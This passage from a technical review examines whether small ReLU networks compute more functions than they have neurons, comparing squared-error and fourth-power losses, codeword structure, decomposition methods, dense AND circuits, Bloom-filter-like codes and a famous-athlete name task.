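The sparse solution has no such complete account. Bhagat and colleagues say that they did not fully reverse-engineer the network. They know which directions the neurons use, but not why training produces these particular weights. The lower limit doesn't explain the weights either. It predicts the loss and the size of the response, but it applies to any 50 functions of the input, and ReLU neurons may not be able to reach it exactly. The rest of the gap between the factorised network and the trained one is also unexplained.

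Whether the trained network computes in superposition also depends on the definition. It spreads 100 functions over 50 neurons, and each output follows a flattened ReLU when one feature is active, so someone who accepts a rough approximation could say that it evaluates more non-linear functions than it has neurons. Bhagat and colleagues' results are consistent with that description, but they refute the argument that made it interesting, that the low loss showed the sharing to be worthwhile for the ReLU task. The labels rewarded sharing because of M. Without M, a network that computes all the functions badly has the same squared error as one that computes half of them well.

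### What this means for the decomposition methods

Researchers had tested two decomposition methods on this network as a case with a known answer. Braun and colleagues reported that attribution-based decomposition found a component for each of the 100 functions. To check this, they removed half of the components at random. The output barely changed if the component for the active feature remained, but the error rose sharply if it was removed. Some components also carried part of a second function.

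Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) repeated the test with a successor method in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. The method splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces and trains a small function to predict which pieces the network needs on a given input. It then shrinks the other pieces by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same. The method split W_in into 100 pieces, one for each input feature, but left W_out, which the older method had also split into 100 parts, as a single block of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues judged the older result wrong and attributed it to a poor setting for the number of active components.

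The reanalysis doesn't make these decompositions incorrect. Both methods describe the weights of a trained network, which are the same whatever one calls the computation. But the 100 pieces of W_in are weaker evidence than they seem, because finding them does not show that the network computes 100 functions accurately. Since the embedding vectors are linearly independent, one can split any W_in into 100 matrices of rank one, each of which responds to only one feature. With sparse inputs, the network then needs only the pieces for the active features. A method that looks for such pieces should find 100 of them whenever all 100 features affect the neurons, even in a layer that mostly reproduces M. It would find 50 in a naive network, so the count does distinguish such a layer from a naive network.

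There was never a known correct answer for W_out in this network. Bushnaq and colleagues write that they were originally unsure whether it contained one mechanism per function or one for all of them. They also report that their result fits an unpublished theory of computation in superposition better than the older result did. That agreement is weak support for the theory, because we would also expect a single output block from a layer that fits the best 50 directions of I + M.

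The original paper's second test network, which splits the 50 neurons into two layers of 25, has the same problem. Its embedding, residual connection and target are of the same kind, so the two layers together also have to produce ReLU(x) + Mx. The researchers used this network to show that a component can extend over several layers. That finding doesn't depend on why the network spreads its functions.

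Neither network tests whether a decomposition method would recover functions that share neurons because sharing helps with the task. That test requires a network trained on clean labels with a loss that rewards sharing. Squared error does not reward it, but a loss that penalises large errors more heavily can.

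## The same toy model trained under a different loss

Lucius Bushnaq, who had helped to build the compressed-computation model, commented under the 2025 post by Bhagat and colleagues that squared error does not push a layer to share 50 neurons among 100 functions. He argued that computation in superposition does many things at low precision, and that a squared-error loss on continuous labels is a poor way to elicit it. He suggested using discrete labels, a loss that penalises outlying errors more heavily, or a multi-step task whose later steps depend on many intermediate results that need only be approximate.

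In July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim reported that the same 50 neurons learn all 100 functions about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error instead of the square.

### Which losses reward sharing

Suppose one network has errors of 0 and 1 on two features, and another has an error of 0.707 on each. The table gives each network's average error when the loss raises errors to different powers.

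| Exponent | Errors 0 and 1 | Errors 0.707 and 0.707 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.06 |

At an exponent of 2, computing one feature well and ignoring the other does as well as spreading the error evenly. The first strategy is better below 2, and the second is better above it. As the exponent grows, the loss depends increasingly on the largest error alone. This brings it closer to the standard of accuracy in the proofs, which bounds the error on every feature and every input.

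With 100 features the advantage is much larger, because an active feature can spread its error over 99 other outputs. Suppose an active feature with value 1 produces g at its own output. If a matrix of rank 50 has diagonal entries that sum to t, the squares of all its entries add up to at least t²/50. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* also relies on this inequality. If all 100 features have the same g, then t = 100g, and the squares add up to at least 200g². The diagonal accounts for 100g², so each active feature produces, on average, a total squared error of at least g² in the other outputs.

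Under squared error, the best even solution therefore minimises (1 − g)² + g². The minimum is 0.5 at g = 0.5, exactly the average for a network that computes half of the features and ignores the rest. Under the L4 loss, a leak spread evenly over 99 outputs costs only g⁴/99, so the quantity to minimise is

(1 − g)⁴ + g⁴/99

The minimum L4 loss is about 0.0056, at g = 0.82, while the network that ignores half of the features still averages 0.5. Sharing could therefore lower the loss by a factor of about 90 for inputs with one active feature. The factor is smaller when several features are active, because their leaks add up.

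### Training on clean labels

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the residual connection, and with it the mixing matrix, so the labels were exactly ReLU(x). In their main experiments they also dropped the 1,000-dimensional embedding, so the neurons took weighted sums of the 100 inputs directly. Each input was non-zero with probability 0.02, so on average two were active at a time.

Under squared error, the network still learned half of the functions almost perfectly and ignored the other half. Under the L4 loss, all 100 features had nearly the same error.

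To measure how evenly a network's error is spread across its features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim calculated the mean squared error of each feature, then divided the standard deviation of these 100 numbers by their mean. This ratio, the coefficient of variation, is 0 if all the errors are equal and 1 if half of the features have no error and the rest have equal errors. The ratio was 0.999 under squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 for the exponents 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8. The change therefore occurs between exponents 2 and 2.5, as expected from the two-feature example, and the fourth power has no special role.

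The naive baseline had about 28 times the trained network's L4 loss. Adding a constant output for the ignored features, which helps on dense inputs, only reduced this to 26 times. A random network had 56 times the trained network's loss.

These comparisons use a loss that favours evenly spread errors. The per-feature error also covers only a feature's own output on inputs where the feature is positive, so it leaves out what that feature leaks into the other outputs. The ranking reverses when all errors are squared and counted. In the replication in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, networks trained under the L4 loss had a mean squared error of 0.00119, compared with 0.00083 for networks trained under squared error. That is 43% higher, close to the 41% that the calculation above predicts for g = 0.82. The L4 network has many small errors in place of a few large ones, but it does not approximate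 the labels better in general.

### Codewords of five to seven neurons

The input weights of the trained network fall into two groups, one around 0.34 and the other around −0.02. Each feature has large weights to five to seven neurons, which form its codeword. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords.

When one feature has the value 1 and all others are zero, the neurons in its codeword receive about 0.34 each and fire. The other neurons receive about −0.02 and output 0. When the feature has the value −1, the codeword neurons receive −0.34 and output 0, while the others receive only 0.02. The layer's output is then close to the correct value, ReLU(−1) = 0.

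The output weights turn these activations back into 100 numbers. Many sets of 100 inputs could produce the same 50 activations, and the pseudoinverse of the input weights gives the set with the smallest sum of squares. The trained output weights are almost exactly a multiple of this pseudoinverse, with a cosine similarity of 0.996. Because the codewords overlap little, the result is also close to reading each feature from the neurons in its own codeword.

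In a rough calculation for perfectly regular codewords, an active feature with value 1 produces about 0.8 at its own output. It adds about 0.1 to the output of each feature that shares one neuron with it, and about −0.06 to the output of each feature that shares none. Slightly more than half of the other features share a neuron with any given one, so these unwanted contributions are fairly even in size, which a fourth-power loss favours.

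Negative inputs interfere differently. Suppose one feature has the value 0.8 and another has −0.5, and their five-neuron codewords share one neuron. That neuron receives an amount corresponding to 0.3 instead of 0.8. If the readout averaged the first feature's five neurons, its output for that feature would be 0.7. The second feature should have no effect on the first, since the ReLU of −0.5 is zero.

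All 100 response curves are nearly identical ReLUs with a slope of about 0.81 for positive inputs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim explain that the slope is below 1 because of interference. Shrinking every output also shrinks the errors that active features cause in the inactive outputs, which are far more numerous. The estimate of 0.82 supports this explanation, but the close agreement is partly luck because the estimate ignores inputs with several active features.

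### Testing the description

If the codeword identifies a feature, the exact sizes of the activations should not matter. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this by placing the activations that one feature produces on the codeword neurons of another, for every pair of features with codewords of equal length. In every case, the largest output belonged to the feature whose neurons received the activations. The description predicts this result, but the test isn't severe. The large weights differ from one another by only about 17% on average, so the transplanted activations were similar to the ones they replaced.

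Rebuilding the network from the description is more demanding. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim kept the list of which neurons belong to which codeword, then set every weight inside a codeword to one value and every weight outside to another. They set the output weights to the pseudoinverse multiplied by a third number. With these three numbers fitted, the rebuilt network's L4 loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network, which has 10,000 separate weights. The list of codewords contains much more information than the three numbers, so they also replaced it with lists of their own.

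| Input weights | Output weights | L4 loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Random codewords of five neurons | scaled pseudoinverse | 1.90 |
| Regular codewords of five neurons | scaled pseudoinverse | 1.67 |
| Random codewords with overlaps reduced | scaled pseudoinverse | 1.36 |
| Regular codewords with overlaps reduced | scaled pseudoinverse | 1.12 |
| Trained codewords, two values | scaled pseudoinverse | 1.13 |
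| Trained codewords, every weight fitted | scaled pseudoinverse | 1.05 |
| Trained codewords, two values | trained | 1.06 |

In a regular code, every codeword has the same length and every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords. To reduce overlaps, a program repeatedly exchanged one neuron between two codewords and kept the exchange if the sum of the squared overlaps did not rise. The best of the designed codes slightly outperformed the trained codewords under the same three-number description. Training therefore found a good code, but its details are not special.

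Counting pairs of neurons explains why five is a good codeword length. If no two codewords are to overlap in more than one neuron, each pair of neurons can appear in only one codeword. Fifty neurons form 1,225 pairs. A codeword of five neurons contains 10 pairs, so 100 codewords need 1,000, which is within the limit. A codeword of six contains 15, so 100 would need 1,500, and some would have to overlap in at least two neurons. Longer codewords spread a feature over more neurons, but beyond five the largest overlaps grow. With twice as many features as neurons, this limit on length increases as the square root of the number of neurons, similar to the codewords of about √d units in the correction layer of Hänni and colleagues. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call their network's resemblance to that theory only suggestive, because the proofs concern ANDs of Boolean features, not ReLUs of continuous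 ones.

### What the description leaves out

The remaining 13% of the loss comes partly from the input weights and partly from the output weights. Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights in those codewords, as one would expect if training reduced the load on heavily used neurons, and this accounts for about 67% of the variation in these weights. But when the researchers fitted every weight separately in a regular code, where every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords, the weights varied almost as much. The number of codewords per neuron therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the researchers offer no other.

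The output weights are easier to explain. Replacing them with a scaled pseudoinverse after training raised the loss by 15%. A network trained from the start with its output weights tied to the pseudoinverse had a loss only 5% higher than the original network's. Most of the 15% increase therefore arose because the input weights had adapted to slightly different output weights.

The random embedding makes no difference as long as it has enough dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions, the network had the same codeword lengths and the same loss under the three-number description, and 99.9% of the swaps succeeded. With only 50 dimensions, where the inputs are also in superposition, the coefficient of variation of the error rose from 0.03 to 0.20. A network ten times larger, with 500 neurons and 1,000 features embedded in 500 dimensions, had a coefficient of 0.06. In these two cases, Ferreira da Silva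 and Heimersheim checked only the spread of the error, not the codewords, and they describe the results as indications rather than confirmations.

### A second comparison of the two losses

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, by Hector Borobia, Elies Seguí-Mas and Guillermina Tormo-Carbó, compares the two losses in networks with 50 to 400 neurons. Of the 400 networks in the study, 120 are untrained controls and 30 have fixed random input weights and trained output weights. The task is again to compute the ReLU of each input without a residual connection, usually with twice as many features as neurons.

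Their main measure of how well the input weights separate the features gives each feature a leverage h between 0 and 1. Any linear readout that returns a feature at full strength also picks up leakage from the other features, and the squared leakage adds up to at least 1/h − 1. A feature with its own neuron can have h = 1 and no leakage, while a feature that is barely represented in the input weights has h close to 0 and very large leakage. The leverages always add up to the number of neurons, so the average leakage is lowest when they are all equal. With 100 features and 50 neurons, that means h = 0.5 for each feature. They divide a network's average leakage by this minimum, so a ratio of 1 means that all features have equal leverage.

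The second measure counts how many Boolean features can be active before a weighted sum of the neurons' inputs with a threshold fails to detect some feature. Below this limit, every feature is detectable, whichever others are active. The table gives the average for each kind of network.

| Neurons | Leakage ratio: squared error, L4, untrained | Limit on active features: squared error, L4, untrained |
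|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18.6, 1.0006, 1.019 | 1.00, 4.49, 3.16 |
| 100 | 25.0, 1.0003, 1.010 | 1.00, 6.02, 4.43 |
| 200 | 29.9, 1.0002, 1.005 | 1.01, 8.04, 6.24 |
| 400 | 32.3, 1.0001, 1.003 | 1.07, 10.51, 8.91 |

The losses differ consistently at every width, and also with four times as many features as neurons. This is good independent evidence that the L4 loss makes networks treat their features evenly and that squared error does not. However, random weights also give a ratio close to 1, so an even code alone doesn't show that a network has learned anything. The gain from training is the difference in the limit on active features. It is 1.3 with 50 neurons, rises to 1.8 with 200 and falls to 1.6 with 400. Borobia and colleagues trained all networks for the same number of steps, so they cannot tell whether the gain has reached its maximum or the largest networks needed longer training.

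They conclude that the loss decides whether a usable linear readout exists at all. That is too strong for the squared-error networks, because the leakage ratio gives great weight to badly represented features and the limit depends only on the worst one. In the 50-neuron networks they examined in detail, leverages ranged from 0.009 to 0.994, as one would expect if about half of the features have clean readouts and the rest have almost none.

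Borobia and colleagues also tested whether rounding each of those networks' outputs to 0 or 1 recovers exactly the right set of active features. The L4 networks succeeded in at least 95% of trials with up to three active features, while the best linear readout of their input weights did so with up to four. The researchers had wrongly predicted that the network's own output would work with more active features than the linear readout. With one active feature, the squared-error networks succeeded only 49% of the time, as one would expect if they ignored half of the features.

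This test can't show whether the networks compute ReLUs. It uses inputs of 0 and 1, for which ReLU(x) equals x, so a network that only stored the features and read them out would pass. The same limitation affects the finding that a squared-error network agrees with a purely linear readout on 99% of test inputs. A neuron that serves one feature with a positive weight behaves linearly whenever the feature isn't negative, but it would still compute the ReLU correctly on the training inputs.

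Scale also explains most of the apparent disagreement between the two papers about the L4 network's output weights. Borobia and colleagues report a relative distance of 0.73 between these weights and the pseudoinverse, which seems inconsistent with a cosine similarity of 0.996. An unscaled pseudoinverse returns only about half of each feature's value, so a slope of 0.81 requires output weights about 1.6 times as large. Scaling the weights by that factor changes the distance but not the cosine similarity.

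### Networks trained with cross-entropy

Language models are trained with cross-entropy rather than either of these losses. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct next token. Neither group of researchers trained a network with it, but the two-feature example suggests when it would reward sharing.

Suppose there are two possible answers, and the network should score the correct one higher by m. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−lead)), where the lead is the correct answer's score minus the other's. If the network ignores the relevant feature, the lead is 0 and the loss is 0.69. A network that handles half of the cases perfectly and ignores the rest has the same squared error as one whose lead falls short by 0.707m in every case.

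| Correct lead | Probability it gives the correct answer | Half perfect, half ignored | Even errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 2.6 | 93% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.35 | 0.21 |

Cross-entropy therefore favours errors that are spread evenly when the features would allow a confident prediction, and uneven errors when the answer would still be uncertain. Predicting text involves both cases, so this example doesn't show which effect dominates in a language model. The L4 result is still relevant to cross-entropy, because the example shows that a loss can reward sharing without being a fourth power.

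The output loss also affects most neurons only through later layers. If a later layer rounds a value to 0 or 1, as the two-ReLU step in the theoretical constructions does, an error of 0.2 has no effect, but an error of 0.5 can change the answer. Training such a network would strongly favor keeping all of a middle layer's errors moderate, whatever the loss at the output. Bushnaq raised this idea in suggesting a task with several steps, but neither campaign tests it, because all their networks have a single layer of neurons.

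### Whether approximate outputs count

The slope of 0.81 is a weak objection to saying that the network computes 100 functions, because the standard of accuracy in the proofs allows any readout, and multiplying every output by 1.23 restores the full slope. The leaks are a stronger objection, because rescaling enlarges them too. At full slope, a single active feature with value 1 must disturb the other 99 outputs by a root mean square of at least 0.1, whatever the weights of the 50 neurons.

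A layer without neurons could compute x/2 + 1/4, which stays within 0.25 of ReLU(x) for every x between −1 and 1. An error bound therefore has to be below 0.25 to show that a network computes anything non-linear. Typical leaks of about 0.1 meet this bound when one feature is active, but they can add up to more than 0.25 when three or more are active, as in about a third of the training inputs. The network therefore computes all 100 functions to a useful accuracy on its sparsest inputs, but it doesn't meet the strict standard on everything it was trained on.

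A larger network of this kind should be considerably more accurate if the number of active features stays the same. With 1,000 features on 500 neurons, the smallest possible average leak falls from 0.1 to about 0.03, and the estimated best slope under the L4 loss rises from 0.82 to 0.91.

The task also makes it unusually easy for functions to share neurons. All 100 functions are the same, and every neuron already applies that function. The network only has to send each input through a few neurons and separate the results, whereas a layer that computes ANDs has to combine different inputs at each neuron. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim list more realistic computations and deeper networks as open questions, including whether anything like the error-correction layers of Hänni and colleagues would appear.

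Even so, training produced the 100 readouts together with the codewords, so the shared functions are part of what the network does. The universal AND construction only makes readouts for millions of ANDs available to a later layer. By the looser definition, the trained network does computation in superposition at low precision. The main network doesn't meet Adler and Shavit's stricter definition, because its inputs and outputs are not in superposition. The versions with 100 features in 50 dimensions and 1,000 features in 500 come closer, but the only evidence for them is that the error is spread over all the features.

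## Other small networks trained or built to share neurons

A network with 50 neurons, trained with squared error to compute 100 ReLU functions, did not learn to share its neurons among them. Other small networks trained with squared error have learned to share neurons, but they either pass their outputs through a further ReLU or use a loss that gives rare cases extra weight. Networks learn still other solutions when they only have to identify which inputs are active, or whether two names belong together.

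### Absolute values on shared neurons

Elhage and colleagues gave the first trained example. Their network has to output the absolute value of each input, and its loss is the squared error weighted by each feature's importance. The obvious design uses two neurons per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When inputs are sparse, training instead puts several features on the same neuron.

If two features share a neuron evenly, each disturbs the other's output by the same amount. The trained networks share neurons unevenly, so one feature disturbs the other's output a lot, while the disturbance in the other direction is small. A different neuron cancels the large disturbance. The cancellation does not need to be precise, because a ReLU on each output turns negative values into 0.

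A small example with three features a, b and c on two neurons shows the effect:

h₁ = ReLU(2a + b), h₂ = ReLU(2a + c)

The output for a is ReLU((h₁ + h₂)/4), the output for b is ReLU(h₁ − h₂) and the output for c is ReLU(h₂ − h₁).

| Active input, with value 1 | h₁, h₂ | Output for a | Output for b | Output for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 1, 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

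Feature a has large input weights and small output weights, so b or c alone adds only 0.25 to its output. Feature a would add 2 to the output for b through h₁, but h₂ subtracts the same amount. Raising a's input weights to 5 and lowering its output weights to match reduces the 0.25 to 0.1. The design fails when b and c are active together, because if their values are equal, they cancel and both outputs are 0.

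These two neurons handle only positive inputs. Two more, with the signs of the weights reversed, handle the negative ones, so four neurons compute three absolute values where the obvious design needs six. This saves two neurons, but the network still doesn't compute more functions than it has neurons. Adam Newgas notes in *Compressed Computation*, his study of the universal AND, that the hidden layers in Elhage and colleagues' experiment were smaller than the number of inputs, so those networks did compute more functions than they had neurons. Newgas objects that the computation was largely trivial. He also argues that with so small a layer it is hard to separate the effect of having too few neurons from the difficulty of working with features that are already in superposition.

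Squared error rewards sharing here because the outputs have ReLUs. Without these ReLUs or added constants, the network would face the same kind of limit as the compressed-computation model. Two neurons would leave a total squared error of at least 1 over the three inputs in the example, compared with 0.125 for the network in the table. But the output ReLUs also weaken the claim. There is one for every function, so the network as a whole has at least as many non-linearities as functions, even though its hidden layer has fewer neurons.

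### A dense circuit for every AND

Newgas removed the output ReLUs and gave the network harder functions to compute. In the main experiment, 1,000 neurons receive 100 Boolean inputs, exactly three of which are active, and a linear readout has to return the AND of each of the 4,950 input pairs. Training adjusts both the neurons and the readout.

On every input, three pairs have both members active, 291 have one and 4,656 have none. An ordinary average of the squared errors would mostly reflect pairs whose AND is trivially false, so Newgas weighted the errors to make the three cases contribute equally. A pair with both members active then counts 97 times as much as a pair with one, and 1,552 times as much as a pair with none.

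Training produced a dense solution, in which every neuron has a nonzero weight for every input. Each neuron's weights take only two values, in a pattern that looks random. Typical values are 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups. The table gives each group's outputs for a bias of 0.05, ignoring all other inputs.

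| Weights on the pair | Share of neurons | Neither active | Only first active | Only second active | Both active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 56% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 and −0.25 | 19% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25 and 0.1 | 19% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| −0.25 and −0.25 | 6% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readout recovers the AND by averaging the output of each group, adding the averages for the two groups whose two weights have the same sign, subtracting the other two averages, and multiplying by four. This gives 0, 0, 0 and 1. With different readout weights, the same four groups can produce any other function of two Boolean inputs, though XOR requires much larger weights than reading a single input.

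Newgas checked this account by plotting each neuron by its weights on a chosen pair and colouring it by its readout weight for that pair's AND. The neurons formed four clusters, with readout weights close to the predicted ones.

Other active inputs add noise to each group's average. In a rough calculation with the typical weights and 1,000 neurons, the readout has a standard error of about 0.06 when one member of the pair is active and 0.12 when neither is. On a typical input, about 150 of the 4,950 readouts would be off by more than 0.25. The network computes far more ANDs than it has neurons, with useful accuracy on average, but with these weights it would fall well short of the strict standard in the proofs.

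Hänni and colleagues also read ANDs from a layer of random weights by adding the neurons whose two weights match in sign and subtracting the rest. Training therefore seems to have contributed little to the neurons themselves. Newgas confirmed this by freezing the first layer at random values and training only the readout, whose weights formed a similar pattern. The two-valued weights lower the loss by only a constant factor compared with random ones. Newgas offers the alternative reading that any set of sparse Boolean features stored along sufficiently random directions allows approximate linear readouts of Boolean functions.

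Newgas's main explanation for why training produces the dense circuit, rather than the one in the proof of universal AND, where each neuron is connected to only a small fraction of the inputs, is that a denser circuit averages over more neurons for each pair of inputs. For d neurons and m inputs, of which s are active, he estimates that the variance of the error is of order s²/d in the dense circuit and s/(√d log² m) in the sparse one. By these formulas, the dense circuit has the lower variance when s is below about √d/log² m.

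That estimate is inconclusive at the size of the experiment, where √d/log² m is about 1.5 and three inputs are active. The proof's formula for the fraction of connections also gives 0.67 at this size, which isn't sparse. A direct comparison supports Newgas better. If each neuron connects to a tenth of the inputs, a pair of inputs shares about ten neurons. When one member of the pair is active along with two unrelated inputs, the readout then averages 0.2 instead of 0, compared with a typical error of 0.06 in the dense circuit. Halving the number of connections would halve this average but leave only two or three shared neurons per pair.

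The other reason is weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, which Newgas expects to spread a computation over many neurons. This is convincing for the readout alone, because spreading one weight evenly over k neurons divides its penalty by k. When both layers can adjust, however, replacing a neuron with k copies and dividing all their weights by √k leaves the output and the total penalty unchanged, so weight decay does not push the network toward either version.

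The dense circuit appeared at almost every width Newgas tried, including 4,950 neurons, enough to compute each AND without error on its own neuron. A shortage of neurons therefore did not cause the sharing.

Sparsity mattered more. With ten or more active inputs, training began to produce degenerate solutions, particularly when the layer had no more neurons than inputs. In one of them, the readout was roughly 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs, giving 0.4 when one was active and 0.8 when both were. When the three cases (neither, one or both active) count equally, 0.4 is the best multiple of the sum for approximating AND, so this network had learned a linear approximation and computed no ANDs.

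### Channels in the signs of the weights

Adler and Shavit's construction for a chosen list of ANDs gives many of them their own channel, a random set of neurons to which both inputs connect. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) reports that trained networks compute Boolean expressions through such channels. The researchers started with networks that learn simple expressions such as `A AND B` and `C OR D`. They look for channels in the signs of the weights and biases and ignore the sizes. Red Hat's *how neural networks might actually think* (2025), a summary by the same researchers, compares this to reading a circuit's wiring diagram instead of measuring its voltages.

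Suppose x₁ and x₂ have positive weights to neurons 1, 2 and 3, x₃ and x₄ have positive weights to neurons 3, 4 and 5, and all the biases are negative. The signs then suggest that the first group of three neurons, or channel, computes x₁ AND x₂ and the second computes x₃ AND x₄. Neuron 3 belongs to both channels, so it responds to all four inputs and looks meaningless by itself. If x₁ and x₃ are active together, neuron 3 may fire by mistake, but the other neurons in both channels stay silent. *Toy Models of Combinatorial Interpretability*, the conference version of the paper, likewise explains that such computations look inscrutable because channels share neurons and interfere with one another.

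This method has the advantage of needing only the weights, and no examples of the network's activity. But shared signs are weak evidence without a comparison. In a layer with random signs, any two inputs both have positive weights on about a quarter of the neurons, so with 1,000 neurons every pair has an apparent channel of about 250, whether or not the task involves that pair. In Newgas's network the number is about 560 for every pair. A channel shows that training has built something only if inputs that the task combines share clearly more neurons than inputs it doesn't combine. A task with a chosen list of ANDs allows this comparison, but universal AND doesn't, because it combines every pair.

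Overlapping channels also don't establish that functions outnumber neurons, since the example computes only two ANDs with five neurons. It is unclear how often the signs of the weights are enough. They are enough in the L4 network because its large weights are positive and its small ones are negative. In general, though, weights of 0.01 and 1 have the same sign but very different effects. Adler and colleagues' evidence concerns Boolean expressions, and they say only that channels potentially underlie other kinds of computation.

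### Codes that work like a Bloom filter

Gibson, who designed the construction that runs one small network at a time, has also trained a network in which each input has a code over shared neurons. *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (2026) compares the network's solution to a Bloom filter, a standard data structure for testing whether an item belongs to a set.

A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. Each possible item has a hash, a fixed set of positions that looks random. Adding an item sets the bits at its positions to 1. To test an item, one checks whether all its positions contain a 1. Suppose item A has the hash {1, 4, 7} and item B has {2, 4, 9}. Adding both sets bits 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9. The filter correctly rejects an item with the hash {1, 2, 5} because bit 5 is 0. It accepts an item with the hash {1, 2, 9} even though nobody added it, which is a false positive. False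 negatives can't occur, because adding an item sets all of its bits.

In Gibson's task, the items are the tokens of an artificial vocabulary much larger than the width of the network's residual stream. Each input is the sum of the embeddings of k random tokens, each multiplied by a random positive coefficient. The network has one layer of ReLU neurons and a residual connection, and it must output a distribution that assigns probability 1/k to each of the k tokens and zero to the others. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the output distribution is from the target. It differs from cross-entropy only by an amount the network can't affect.

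Gibson first describes a network with weights set by hand. Each token's embedding is positive at the positions of its hash and zero elsewhere. In the sum, a position has a positive value r if it belongs to the hash of at least one active token. The size of r varies with the coefficients and with the number of hashes that overlap there. The neurons remove this variation. If every active token contributes at least 1 at each of its positions, then

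r − ReLU(r − 1)

is 1 at every position in the union of the hashes and 0 everywhere else. The score for a token is then the number of its positions that lie in the union. All active tokens have the highest possible score, and so do any false positives. Multiplying the scores by a large constant before converting them to probabilities gives these tokens nearly all the probability, in equal parts.

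With 300 positions, hashes of 21 positions and ten active tokens among 10,000, this scheme has a false positive on fewer than one input in a hundred. Doubling both the width and the hash length roughly squares the chance that a given inactive token passes, so the chance of failure falls exponentially with width. Gibson contrasts this with ordinary superposition, where every readout has some error that shrinks only as a power of the width.

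The trained network closely resembles this design. Its input weights again fall into two groups, which give each token a binary hash. The large negative output weights are in exactly the same places as the large positive input weights, as expected if each neuron reduces the values that its own tokens have raised. Gibson also expressed the residual stream in terms of the hash positions. The values inside the union were spread over several clusters before the neurons, apparently according to how many hashes overlapped, and lay in a fairly narrow range after them.

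The network's mistakes are better evidence for a Bloom filter than its weights are. On most inputs, nearly all the probability went to the correct tokens, but on a small, separate group of inputs their total was clearly lower. In the cases Gibson examined, the hash of one extra token lay entirely inside the union, and that token received about the same probability as the correct ones. Tokens whose hash had one position outside the union all received a similar, much smaller probability. The network also handled more active tokens than it had seen in training. All of these results are what we would expect from a Bloom filter.

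The account doesn't explain why the probabilities of the active tokens are so nearly equal. When Gibson estimated each token's score from its large weights alone, the estimates varied more than the output did. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that almost the same things remain unexplained in this network and their own, such as why the large weights are not uniform.

The loss suits a method whose only errors are false positives, because it penalizes them less than false negatives. If ten tokens should each have a probability of 0.1 and the network spreads the probability equally over those ten and an eleventh, the divergence is 0.10. If it instead gives one of the ten a probability of one in a million, the divergence is about 1.06.

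Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compare the two networks and stress that identifying the active inputs is a different task from computing a function of their values. Gibson's network should give the same answer for large and small coefficients, so it can remove the effect of overlaps by cutting off every value at the same level. A network that computes ReLU(x) has to return 0.3 for an input of 0.3 and 0.9 for 0.9. The same cut-off would erase the difference between these outputs, so interference stays in the output. Identification is still non-linear when the coefficients vary, because each token's target is a step function of its coefficient. One layer in Gibson's construction evaluates far more of these step functions than it has neurons, with help from the final conversion into probabilities.

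### Eight athletes and two strategies

A task with famous names shows how easily a network can avoid computing the functions a researcher has in mind. The input is a first name and a last name from a list of eight athletes, and each name has its own coordinate. The network should answer "famous" if both names belong to the same athlete, as in "Babe Ruth" or "Peyton Manning" but not "Peyton Ruth". Eight neurons could solve this, each computing the AND of one athlete's first and last names.

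A handcrafted network can detect famous pairs, meaning a first and last name that belong to the same athlete, with six neurons. Each athlete has a three-bit code, which is assigned to both names. Each neuron corresponds to one position in the code and one bit value. It computes ReLU(first + last − 1), where first and last are each 1 if that name's code has that value at that position, and 0 otherwise. A famous pair agrees in all three positions, so three neurons fire. Any other pair agrees in at most two. Adding up the neurons' outputs and subtracting 2.5 therefore gives 0.5 for a famous pair and at most −0.5 for any other. Each additional bit requires two more neurons and doubles the number of athletes, so 12 neurons are enough for 64.

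Each neuron helps recognise half of the athletes, and an athlete's three neurons all fire together only for that athlete. The layer thus makes eight ANDs available on six neurons, or 64 on 12. Reading out an AND requires a threshold, because the average of an athlete's three neurons is 2/3, not 0, for another athlete whose code differs in one bit.

A six-neuron network trained on the task used this mechanism only in part. A couple of its neurons raised the output for famous full names in the way described. Others worked in pairs to lower the output for combinations that were not famous. Each pair of neurons gives every first name its own score and the matching last name the opposite score, so the scores of a famous full name add up to 0. If Babe has 1, Ruth −1, Peyton 2 and Manning −2, then "Peyton Ruth" gives 2 − 1 = 1. One neuron computes ReLU(total) and the other ReLU(−total), so both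 output 0 for a famous full name and exactly one is active for any other combination. Together they compute the absolute value of the total, using the two-neuron design that Elhage and colleagues' networks improved on.

These two neurons solve the whole task for any number of athletes, provided that no name belongs to more than one athlete. One neuron would not be enough, because the totals for "Babe Ruth" and "Peyton Manning" add up to the same number as those for "Babe Manning" and "Peyton Ruth", so no single cut-off can accept the first two and reject the others. Using only two neurons requires precise scores. With a million athletes and scores between −1 and 1, some scores can differ by only about two millionths.

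Training can also find the two-neuron solution directly. It did so reliably when the neurons let a small part of negative values through and the scores started out negative. Other starting points required help, such as the random variation from training on small batches. Randomly changing all the weights by about 10% reduced the accuracy, but further training restored it.

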